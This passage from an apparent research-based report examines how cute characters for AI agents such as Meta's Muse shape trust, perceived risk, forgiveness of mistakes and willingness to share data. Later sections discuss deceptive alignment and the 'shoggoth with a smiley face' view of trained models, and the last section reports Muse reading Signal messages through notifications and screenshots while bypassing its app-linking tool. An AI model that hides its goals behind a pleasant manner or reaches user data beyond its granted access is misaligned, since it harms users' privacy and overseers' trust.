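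Yu and Liu also found that people who thought the device was cuter saw it as slightly less risky, but the correlation was only −0.13, so the two ratings shared less than 2% of their variation. The volunteers were probably bolder than most people, since all of them had used a voice assistant before and Yu and Liu describe them as inclined to take risks.

### Less intimidating, but not always more trusted

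*The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on unease, using photographs of 251 robots. In the study, 156 people recruited online rated how cute the robots were and what emotions they aroused. Another 152 people rated how much they would like to take care of, help or protect the robots. Each person saw about 50 robots.

The cuter a robot was, the less people felt distressed, disturbed, irritated or alert when they looked at it (a strong correlation of −0.77). Cuteness had an equally strong positive correlation with the wish to give care (0.77).

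These figures compare each robot's average ratings, but individual raters disagreed a lot about which robots were cute, so a character that most people find adorable won't appeal to some users. The study can't show that cuteness caused the calmer feelings, because the robots also differed in many other ways. The same people also rated both cuteness and emotions, so a person's mood could have affected both ratings. The result on care is more convincing in that respect because the two ratings came from different people.

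Experiments that alter a character's face give better evidence of cause. According to Perugia and colleagues, Chen and Jia varied how babyish the proportions of five robots' faces were, and people trusted the babyish versions more. In this 2023 study, 175 people rated the pictures online, and the difference was small (4.82 against 4.68). The difference is also hard to interpret, because Chen and Jia describe a five-point scale but report some averages above 5. *When Trustworthiness Meets Face* describes a randomised experiment in which 211 people saw different versions of a social robot. They trusted it more with round eyes than with narrow ones.

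Berque and colleagues, whom Perugia and colleagues also cite, got a different result with virtual robots. People found the babyish designs less intimidating, more approachable and more comfortable to be with, but no more trustworthy. That would be only a partial success for a company selling agents, but it might be the best result for users, who could then judge what an agent does without being frightened of it or having already decided to trust it.

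In *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, Zhang and Liu (2026) randomly assigned 346 Chinese university students to see a picture of either a cute AI avatar or a less cute one. Students who saw the cute avatar rated it warmer (4.56 versus 3.70 on a seven-point scale) and less cold (3.36 versus 4.16) than the other group rated the less cute one.

The students then judged what the avatar would do if it controlled a railway switch and could save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person. On average, they put the chance that the cute avatar would divert the trolley at 63%, compared with 72% for the other avatar. They expected the cute avatar to be less willing to kill someone deliberately. None of the other experiments came closer to measuring perceived threat, but this is still not a close measure, because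 an AI that leaves the switch alone lets five people die. The students may have thought the cute avatar was more passive rather than safer.

### Serious tasks and realistic faces

Cuteness seems to matter less when the task is serious. Perugia and colleagues describe another study, in which Guo and colleagues found that people were more willing to interact with a cute service robot for entertainment or friendly conversation, but that cuteness made no difference for financial advice or car repairs. An agent that fills out insurance forms and drafts emails to a lawyer does work closer to financial advice than to friendly conversation.

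People can even trust a cartoonish character less than a realistic one. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag tested AI-generated science presenters on 491 people, who trusted the more realistic ones more. Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication* reports that the less trusted presenters were cartoon-like, and that viewers thought them less benevolent and less competent. The lower benevolence is surprising, because you might expect a cartoon to seem well-meaning. Perhaps viewers felt that a cartoon wasn't taking them or the science seriously.

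In *From Cuteness to Conversion*, Manewitsch, Kaiser and colleagues found that cuteness increased trust in advertising, but only for one kind of message. They showed more than 3,200 people in the United States an invented Instagram post in which a computer-generated influencer promoted a thermal mug. When the post was about social values such as sustainability, people trusted an anime-style influencer with large eyes more than a realistic woman, and the anime version made them more interested in buying the mug. When the post was about practical matters such as insulation, the anime version had no advantage.

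Both experiments varied the character's realism as well as its cuteness, so neither can isolate the effect of cuteness. Along with Guo's result, they suggest that a cute character helps most when people want warmth and least when they want information or a job done properly.

An initial attraction may also fade. Perugia and colleagues cite research by Maeiro and colleagues in which a robot's cuteness affected people's initial interest but not whether they accepted it. Acceptance depended on how useful they thought the robot was and how well they expected it to perform. If the same is true of agents, Jolly might persuade someone to open Muse once, but the quality of Muse's work would determine whether they kept using it.

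### Eeriness and annoyance

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for robots as the robots become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human strikes them as eerie. Researchers call this dip in affinity the uncanny valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of how the uncanny valley affects trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect. Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations, with little real interaction.

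Dots should largely avoid the uncanny valley because a cloud with a face looks nothing like a person. A character can be cute without being human-like, and among the 251 robots in Perugia's study, cuteness and human-likeness were almost unrelated.

Too much cuteness may be a bigger risk. Chen and Jia's experiment included Flobi, a robot originally modeled on a little girl. Making Flobi's face more babyish lowered its trust rating from 4.61 to 4.29. The same change raised the rating of Pepper, a robot with a more abstract face. Jolly is a fuzzy toy, not a child, so it is probably more like Pepper, but five robots are too few to establish a rule.

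Some people distrust any face on a machine. *Human-robot interaction* reports a survey in which 37 people, half of the participants, said they would trust the first robot they saw. After they saw a version with a face, 20 of the 37 were unsure or no longer trusted it. But about half of those who had been unsure of the first robot said they would trust the one with a face. One participant wanted robots to be "Less human-like as this makes them feel more deceptive". An average of everyone's answers would not show that the face reassured some people and put others off.

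These studies are poorly suited to detecting the kind of annoyance Clippy caused, because it takes time to develop. Participants who watch one video or rate a set of photographs have no chance to get tired of a character, but an agent's owner may see its character every day.

### Are Japanese users more at ease?

In *Cuteness in avatar design* (Lieber-Milo, Amichai-Hamburger and colleagues, 2024), 305 students in Israel and 180 in Japan rated three baby-faced avatars and three adult-looking ones. Students in both countries found the baby-faced avatars more pleasant and more approachable. The effect on approachability was modest, explaining about 3% of the variation in ratings not due to other factors (partial eta squared = 0.032). The study is a partial test of a common explanation for Japan's many mascots, which is that Japanese people are more comfortable with cute machines.

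Lieber-Milo and colleagues concluded that the cute avatars had a similar advantage in Israel and Japan. But the test they report combines country with gender and the avatar's ethnicity, so it could have missed a simple difference between the two countries.

The Japanese students didn't consistently like the cute avatars more than the Israeli students did, however. They rated the white avatar as cuter (3.40 against 3.16), but the Asian avatar (3.02 against 3.23) and the Black one (2.76 against 3.06) as less cute. Perugia and colleagues also cite a comparison of Japan and the United States in which people in both countries preferred to be around cute robots.

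This is evidence against the idea that cute machines appeal only to Japanese users. It doesn't show whether Japanese people are more relaxed about machines in general, because both studies compared cute designs with less cute ones. Lieber-Milo's avatars also represented people in online conversations, not AI systems. Familiarity could still affect, for example, whether an adult finds Jolly patronising.

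### Who relaxes most

Differences between individuals may matter more than nationality. In Perugia's study, people who tended to see minds and intentions in machines found the robots cuter, but also felt stronger negative emotions toward them. Women rated the robots as cuter than men did, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much sympathy people generally felt for others.

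Older participants had slightly fewer negative emotions and were more willing to look after the robots. Most of the other studies provide little evidence about age. Lieber-Milo and Zhang recruited students, and nearly two thirds of Yu and Liu's volunteers were between 21 and 30.

People's existing fears also seem to limit what cuteness can do. In Yu and Liu's study, people who found a voice assistant cute were more likely to feel it was like company, but this link was weaker among those who thought such devices risky. Their estimates imply a link of about 0.74 for people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation below average and 0.40 for those one standard deviation above. This is again a pattern in people's ratings, so it may not show what would happen if a company made its character cuter.

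People's knowledge of a subject also matters. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested human-like designs, though not cute ones, for an AI system that helped with financial decisions. In their online experiment with 1,256 people, human-like designs increased trust, which in turn made the system seem less risky. For people who knew little about finance, part of this reduction came from cognitive trust, which is based on judging how reliable and capable something is.

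Those people are also the least likely to notice bad financial advice. If cute characters work in a similar way, they may most easily reassure the people who probably need it least, those who weren't very worried in the first place and don't know enough to check the agent's work.

### From liking a picture to using an agent

None of these studies measured how wary people were of a current AI agent with access to their accounts. Jolly and Dots were less than three months old in early December 2026, so researchers have had little time to test them. To test the effect of cuteness, Meta or OpenAI could randomly give new users either a cute character or a plain symbol, then count how many in each group connected an inbox.

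A few researchers have recorded what people do with cute robots. Perugia and colleagues describe a study in which Feng and colleagues filmed people spending a minute with each of five robotic soft toys. A childlike shape and an infantile voice led people to act more caringly toward the toys, but beyond a certain point extra realism added less. However, caring for a soft toy involves no risk to the person doing it.

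In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. They pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it. A tablet on the robot showed a face with either large eyes in the middle or smaller eyes higher up. People found the face with large eyes much cuter (4.0 against 2.79 on a five-point scale).

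Participants gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive responses for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot. The difference was not statistically significant, even in a one-sided test that looked only for extra praise (p = 0.061), and the evidence would have been weaker in a two-sided test. A larger study would be worthwhile because some robots learn from such feedback, and one that receives too much praise can get stuck repeating poor work. Eggers and colleagues combined responses to successes and failures in their ratio, so it is unclear whether people praised the cute robot when it did badly.

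What people say about trust can differ from how they act. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people tended to report more trust in an adviser that looked more human. But when deciding whether to use its advice, they relied mainly on how good the advice was. A user might likewise call Jolly trustworthy on a questionnaire but judge Muse by its results. To do that, the user has to see the results, which is less likely when an agent works in the background.

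## What a cute character suggests about an AI's abilities and dangers

A user who plans to judge an agent by its results must first decide what to let it try. That decision depends on how capable and well-meaning the user thinks the agent is, and how much harm they think it could do. A cute character could change each of these beliefs separately. Jolly's round cheeks might make Muse seem kind, harmless and a little slow, but only the impression of slowness would make users more careful.

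People combine beliefs about AI's abilities and dangers in different ways. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ______" and collected more than 12,000 responses. "Tool", "brain" and "thief" were among the most common answers, according to AIhub. The comparisons ranged from warm (a friend) to cold (a thief), and from great ability (a genie) to little (an animal). A genie is able and obedient, but it can still ruin someone who words a wish badly.

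The damage an AI agent can do depends largely on which accounts it can reach and how fast it works. Even an agent that often misunderstands instructions could send the wrong contract to 300 clients within a minute. In people, ability and the power to do harm usually go together. A toddler, for example, can't book a flight or empty a bank account. A childlike character might therefore lead users to doubt the agent's answers, which is sensible, but also to assume wrongly that nothing much could go wrong.

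### Calling an AI a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested childlike descriptions of an AI before ChatGPT, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). They told different groups that a travel bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. Another group read no description. Everyone then used the bot to choose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris.

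The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who typed neutral replies and did not know which description the participant had read. The service was therefore much the same under every description. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that a human was typing, which left 140 participants.

Before the conversation, people who had read the "toddler" or "teenager" description rated the bot's expected usability at 2.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.10 for people who had read either expert description and 2.99 for those who had read none. Afterwards, people rated the supposed toddler or teenager as more usable than the supposed expert (4.02 against 3.58) and were more inclined to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which people judge a service by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations.

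A second experiment, with about 20 people for each description, suggests that describing an AI's abilities slightly modestly does little to increase people's intention to use it. The AI described as a toddler scored 4.42 for intended future use, but the one described as a "young student" scored 3.55, close to the trained professional's 3.35.

Low expectations also make people less interested in trying a bot. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description of the bot without using it. Their interest in trying it averaged 1.63 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. If Jolly made people think of Muse as a toddler, Meta would probably have trouble getting people to open the app. Perhaps a picture lowers expectations less than the word "toddler" does, or Meta's advertisements about booking travel and sending email offset the effect.

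A childlike label made people doubtful for the few minutes before they used the bot, then left them more enthusiastic than an expert label did. That enthusiasm was reasonable in the experiment, because a competent human was playing the bot. Khadpe and colleagues did not test a bot that failed at its task, and they measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

They also tested only words, and said that visual images such as the cartoon Clippy still needed study. In a preliminary survey, people rated a bot described as a toddler slightly less warm than one described as a trained professional (3.36 against 3.62), so a childlike label isn't necessarily a warm one.

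### Newer tests with language models

More recent experiments have used real language models, though not cute pictures. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, with an average age of about 21, talk to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show every combination of low, medium and high warmth and competence.

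The warmest version seemed more human-like than the coldest by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence made no clear difference. Trust depended more on competence than on warmth. It rose by 2.3 points between the least and most competent versions, but by only 0.6 between the coldest and warmest. Friendliness also had a small effect on perceived usefulness, about half a point, even though the instructions about competence were the same.

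Beliefs about motives can also affect judgements of ability. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, participants all talked to the same AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and thought it performed better. Not everyone necessarily believed what they read, so the people who thought the AI was caring may have differed from the others in other ways.

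A babyish mascot might lower people's expectations of its ability because it resembles a child, but also raise them because it seems well-intentioned. That could be one reason cute tourism mascots seemed more competent in one of Xu's studies but not in the other.

### When beliefs changed but reliance did not

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as beliefs. They made three videos, each less than five minutes long, one each presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared a narrator, introduction and conclusion, and had similar graphics. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch one of the videos or none. They then asked participants how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities,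 such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

People who had watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to language models than everyone else did (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). They gave higher ratings for thinking abilities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. Yet they trusted the models' answers less than people who had watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77), so people can evidently think a machine has something like a mind and still doubt what it says.

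Nine months later, another 604 people watched the same videos or none and answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply included the claims that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal and that scuba diving was completely banned there. Chen and colleagues counted a participant as relying on Theta whenever the two gave the same answer.

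The companion video again increased belief in the models' mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video.

The machine video had almost the opposite effect. It did not change beliefs about mental capacities, but its viewers agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They agreed with 87% of the consistent replies, slightly more than average, so they were not simply more sceptical. The video may have encouraged them to look for faults, but Chen and colleagues did not establish why it worked.

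Everyone relied on Theta too much. Participants agreed with 71% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which implies that they got roughly 45% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The questions were obscure and some of the true answers were surprising, so this result doesn't fairly represent ordinary use. But it shows that people can rely heavily on an AI whatever they believe about its mind.

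Replacing a friendly character with a plain symbol might likewise change what users believe about an agent without changing how often they accept its work. Accepting an answer to a trivia question is also much less risky than letting an agent send email, so neither result shows how users would act if an agent had access to their inbox.

### What people believe about the dangers

Nobody seems to have tested whether a cute character changes how much damage people think an AI agent could do. The closest experiment with cute pictures is probably Xiang and Park's, in which a cute virus made a health risk seem smaller. But a virus on a warning poster depicts the danger itself, whereas Jolly represents a helper that might become dangerous.

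*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs about AI's dangers directly, but varied wording instead of looks. The analysis included 815 Americans, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some versions used human-like language, such as saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others gave the same information in mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics including losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and AI's effect on society.

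The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of a plausible size. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including the one about losing control. For language models alone, the result on control was inconclusive.

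The other 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The evidence on testing is less convincing, and some of the apparent change could come from the questions, which were different before and after the reading. Even these articles did not clearly change people's views about losing control of AI.

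In this experiment, what a text said about AI mattered more than how human its language made AI sound. A company that wants users to understand an agent's powers would probably do better to state them than to make the agent look sterner. But a few pages of reading can't show the effect of seeing a friendly character every day for a year. Hou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for repeated exposure to human-like language.

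If a childlike character makes an agent seem both less able and less dangerous, the user might delegate too much even while underestimating the agent's ability. The agent in the earlier delegation example succeeds 85% of the time at a task that requires 90%. If its character lowers the user's estimate of its success rate to 80%, but also makes the user expect a failure to lose 30 points instead of 90, the user will require a success rate of only 75% and hand over the task.

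Underestimating an agent's ability could also be dangerous by itself. For instance, someone who thinks an agent is too simple to find an old password in an email may see no reason to delete the email before connecting the account. People's estimates don't necessarily rise as the technology improves. Chen's participants attributed less thinking ability to language models in August 2025 than the earlier group had in November 2024 (5.22 against 5.58), although the models had become more capable. The two groups were not perfectly comparable, since the researchers screened the first by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used it.

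More reassuringly, someone who thinks an agent has a toddler's judgement may keep it away from anything important, as people do with toddlers. That would prevent accidents, but users would also miss out on help from an agent that deserved more trust. Khadpe's third experiment gives some support to the idea that people would be this cautious, because they were reluctant even to try the supposed toddler. Once they had tried it, though, they were keener on it than on the supposed professional.

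### Whether use corrects the first impression

First impressions of a robot's looks can fade. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Paetzel and Castellano in which people played collaborative games with a robot. The players found it eerie at first, which may have made it seem less competent, but as they kept playing they found it less eerie and more competent.

Working with Theta seems to have corrected some beliefs in Chen's second study too. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who worked with Theta before rating language models gave the models less credit for thinking than those who rated them first (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video, but there was no clear effect across all groups combined. Theta's faults were unusually easy to notice because half its replies contradicted themselves. Users of a real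 agent that fails less often, or less visibly, would have fewer chances to correct their beliefs.

Looking for a chatbot's faults does not necessarily make people warier of it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. The participants held 551 conversations with it and could flag anything that seemed wrong. They often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they thought the chatbot was more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

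A failed attempt to break an AI is some evidence that it is reliable, but how much depends on the tester's skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all chatbots have a serious hidden bias and that an amateur would expose it in one session out of ten. After a session with no problems, the chance that the chatbot is biased falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

If an expert would expose the bias eight times out of ten, a session in which the expert finds none lowers the chance that the AI is biased from 50% to about 17%. An amateur is less likely to expose the bias, so finding none should reassure them much less.

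*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, from the University of Maryland, reports that users tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts. A user might confirm that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb but overlook a subtle social bias. It also reports that people took a professional tone, fast replies and citations as signs of reliability. None of these traits is cute, which suggests that a sober assistant such as Apple's Siri can also gain unearned trust.

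The rise in trust among people who did find problems is harder to explain. Some may have expected worse and had reason to feel relieved, while others may have found the chatbot useful. Ordinary use could also raise trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in a chatbot they had just used at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for automation in general. That comparison is weak evidence, because someone may trust a chatbot more than a factory robot without having learned anything from using it.

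People can also learn to doubt particular answers without changing their general view. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warned people about risks while they used chatbots. After using it, participants thought the replies were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers later asked about conversations without the warnings, 27 of 45 participants described more caution, closer scrutiny or less trust. Asking only about overall trust would not have revealed most of these changes.

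A user's early experience with an AI agent may come mainly from small tasks, such as sorting newsletters. Success at these is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a malicious email or an ambiguous instruction. A cute character could make the problem worse if it led people to start with small tasks and then treat a few good weeks as a thorough test, but researchers have not yet studied this.

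### The shoggoth with a smiley face

AI researchers have their own cartoon about misleading friendliness. It shows an AI as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster covered in eyes and tentacles from a 1930s horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. The Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted the earliest known picture of this kind on 30 December 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with smiley face*. *Meme in AI* describes two shoggoths side by side. One is labelled "GPT-3", after an OpenAI language model, and the other is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wears a small smiley-face mask.

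RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training in which people judge a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Before this training, a model has learned to continue almost any text, including threats, lies and bad advice. The drawing illustrates the argument that later training adds a pleasant manner but leaves most of the system as it was. If so, a polite conversation reveals little about what the system would do when that manner fails.

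The picture spread quickly. Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that drew about 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Around the same time, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free". Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth* recounts that a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth". In a lecture for the RLHF Book, Lambert says the meme is now less about this form of training than about how little people understand the models.

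Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older relatives of the shoggoth. By that reasoning, Pipo-kun is a smiley mask on a police force. The argument behind the shoggoth drawing applies fully to pictures such as Pipo-kun and Jolly, but less clearly to a trained character, because that character is part of the system that writes the emails.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, argues that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting text requires it to work out what different people would say. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits, such as kindness or honesty, largely determine how the AI behaves.

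Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who secretly sabotages code is likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training made the whole character more malicious. This broader change did not occur when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then merely obedient.

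Researchers can also alter the character inside a model. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes a pattern of neural activity linked to behaving like a helpful professional. Researchers prevented some harmful outputs by keeping that activity within limits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example of the opposite change, in which researchers pushed Google's Gemma model away from the Assistant. When asked to play a judge, Gemma introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI, before the change and wrote "I am the gavel" after it.

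These experiments show that training a character affects behaviour, but someone who likes the shoggoth drawing could reply that they also show how easily a character can change. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant explains. They contrast the masked shoggoth, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes, with a neutral program that runs the character and has no purposes. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* connects the shoggoth view to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests while pursuing something else. The LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model* includes a comparison with a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through a parent's lectures and whose opinions barely change with more of them.

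A steady, considerate manner is therefore some evidence of how an assistant will behave in ordinary conversations, and weaker evidence of how it will behave in unusual ones. Even a trained character can be harmful without seeming so. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, had a language model write stories about different helpers. One was friendly and gave correct advice. Another sounded like a confident expert but gave advice that would harm anyone who followed it, and the instructions for writing this character required that nothing except the advice reveal that it was harmful.

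## Mistakes, private data and access to accounts

When an AI agent makes a mistake, its user has to decide whether to forgive it, check its other work or take away its access. Experiments suggest that people forgive a cute assistant more easily. There is weaker evidence that they are also more willing to trust a cute machine with private information.

### Forgiving a cute assistant

In *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) report seven laboratory experiments on AI assistants in tourism and hospitality. They made assistants cute through appearance, voice or way of speaking, and found that customers were more tolerant of failures by cute assistants.

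Lv and colleagues trace this tolerance to two causes. One is tenderness, the gentle feeling that a puppy or a small child arouses. A customer who feels tender towards an assistant may go easy on it, as most people do with a child who spills a drink. In a study by Perugia and colleagues that used photographs of robots, people were more inclined to look after the cuter ones. This gives the explanation some support, though none of those robots had failed at anything.

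The other cause is performance expectancy, or how well customers expect the assistant to do its job. The simplest explanation is that a cute assistant lowers expectations, so its failures disappoint people less. Low expectations seem to have helped Khadpe's travel bot similarly, since people liked it better when it was presented as a toddler than as an expert. But high expectations could also make people tolerant, because someone who thinks an assistant is generally good may dismiss a failure as a fluke. Unlike someone with low expectations, that person probably isn't checking the assistant's work.

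A third cause may be that cuteness makes mistakes seem less severe. In a paper on service robots, Chen et al. cite earlier research that found this effect with software errors. A user affected in this way would underestimate the loss from a failure, like the user in the delegation example who put it at 30 points when it was really 90. Tenderness, by contrast, needn't distort anyone's beliefs, since people can forgive a mistake while knowing exactly how much they lost.

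Lv and colleagues also found that the effect of cuteness depended on how severe the failure was and whether customers were short of time. A hotel guest might forgive a cute assistant for getting the breakfast hours wrong, but not for cancelling the room. The finding on severity agrees with the experiments on company scandals, in which a baby face or a cute logo stopped helping once the harm was widespread or repeated.

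The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. A failure matters more when time is short, so a traveller about to miss a train has little patience for a charming assistant. But the students in Gorn's study still favoured the baby-faced boss when they had to remember a long number, apparently because they had no attention left to correct their first impression. A busy user might therefore judge a delay harshly but overlook a subtle error.

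### When forgiveness hides a fault

Forgiving small mistakes is often sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves its user 5 minutes a day by sorting email, but on one day in 20 it misfiles something that takes 20 minutes to find. The average daily gain is

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 minutes.

A user who gives up on the agent after the first lost email misses out on this gain, so a character that persuades them to continue helps them.

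Some serious faults look like small mistakes at first, though. For example, a stray message about somebody else's shopping could be something the agent harmlessly made up, or it could mean the agent is mixing up customers' accounts. People may well be less forgiving of severe failures, but that protects them only when they can tell a failure is severe.

Forgiveness can also keep the company from learning about a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects one user in 1,000, and the company tries out its agent on 5,000 people. About five of them will encounter the fault. If each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that the company hears from at least one of them is

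1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If a cute character makes people half as likely to complain, the chance falls to

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Once the agent has 10 million users, about 10,000 of them will encounter the fault, and the company will almost certainly hear about it whether or not the agent has a cute character. But by then the fault will have affected thousands of people.

These figures are based on the assumption that cuteness suppresses complaints, which Lv's experiments on tolerance make plausible but don't establish. A pilot study by Eggers and colleagues, in which people praised or criticised a robot arm, provides a few more hints. Some participants encouraged the robots, and one said the robot "is trying his best". The robot's gripper broke on the second day. Participants who judged it with the broken gripper liked the robots less, but their balance of praise and criticism followed a similar pattern.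 The study had only 14 participants and its main result was inconclusive, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

People can judge a program too generously even when it doesn't have a cute face. Eggers and colleagues describe an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing *Tetris* terribly.

Eggers and colleagues also simulated how too much praise affects a program that learns from it, using a simple game in which a character has to reach treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, the original learning program never scored above −18. A modified program compared the feedback with the results of each move, and if the user praised too many bad moves, it began to treat some of the praise as criticism. It scored higher, though not above zero within ten rounds. The correction works only if the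 program has a measure of success besides the user's approval. An AI company could similarly check users' star ratings against how often they redo an agent's work.

### Machines that look discreet

*A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots'* (Lindblom, Van Otterdijk and Torresen, 2024), from the University of Oslo, asked 50 people with little or no experience with robots how they thought three robots would affect their privacy. The participants watched videos of PLEO, which looks like an animal; Pepper, which looks like a child; and TIAGo, which is mechanical and asymmetrical.

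Participants thought PLEO would protect their privacy best. They considered Pepper more invasive, and TIAGo, which they found hard to interpret, the most invasive. Lindblom and colleagues concluded that a cute design like PLEO's may lead people to trust a robot more and so be willing to share their data. They also discuss cuteness as a possible dark pattern.

The effect of cuteness can't be isolated from the ranking, because the robots also differ in shape and movement. Pepper is childlike too, so PLEO's advantage may have come from looking like an animal. People confide in pets partly because pets can't repeat what they hear, and some participants may have assumed the same of a robot pet. Participants also gave opinions about robots on a screen, and the study did not test whether they would hand over any data. A robot's effect on privacy depends on what it records, where the recordings go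 and who can access them, which people can't judge from its shape.

In an article for The Conversation, researchers who study home robots such as Jibo and Kuri argue that designers deliberately make these machines look weak. Some have no limbs, some can't speak and others can't move. Their owners feel more powerful than the robots and want to help them, even though the robots have cameras and internet connections. A robot without arms can do less physical damage, but it can still record video inside the home. Digital media scholar Luke Stark, cited in the article, argues that people are less guarded about privacy when they feel warmly towards a device. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of what owners told their robots.

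Similarly, Justin Joseph, the public relations scholar at Boston University, told Sataua that people may infer from an agent's friendly character that it is "safe, trustworthy, easy to use" before they have much experience of its work. That is a prediction, and most respondents to the Vogue Business survey mentioned earlier were still unwilling to share their card details. But their answers don't show how many would refuse to shop with Muse, which can pay with a single-use card number. Someone could sensibly refuse to share their own card number with an agent and still let Muse make a purchase for them.

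### A reminder about a sister's message

Muse, Meta's AI agent, has a cute character and extensive access. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they didn't want. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds the agent.

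One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She said she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall it asking. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. He said he discovered this after Muse messaged him about apps he had never connected.

Signal scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The recipient's phone unscrambles the message to display it, and may show part of it in a notification. An app with permission to read notifications can therefore see that text without breaking the encryption.

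Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse got them from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone, as *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

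These tests are good evidence that Muse could reach the messages, but they don't show why it brought up the sister's message unprompted, because the testers had asked it to read Signal. In both successful tests, Muse bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps to the agent. Someone who checked only their linked apps could have concluded that Muse had no access to Signal.

### Whose bank balances?

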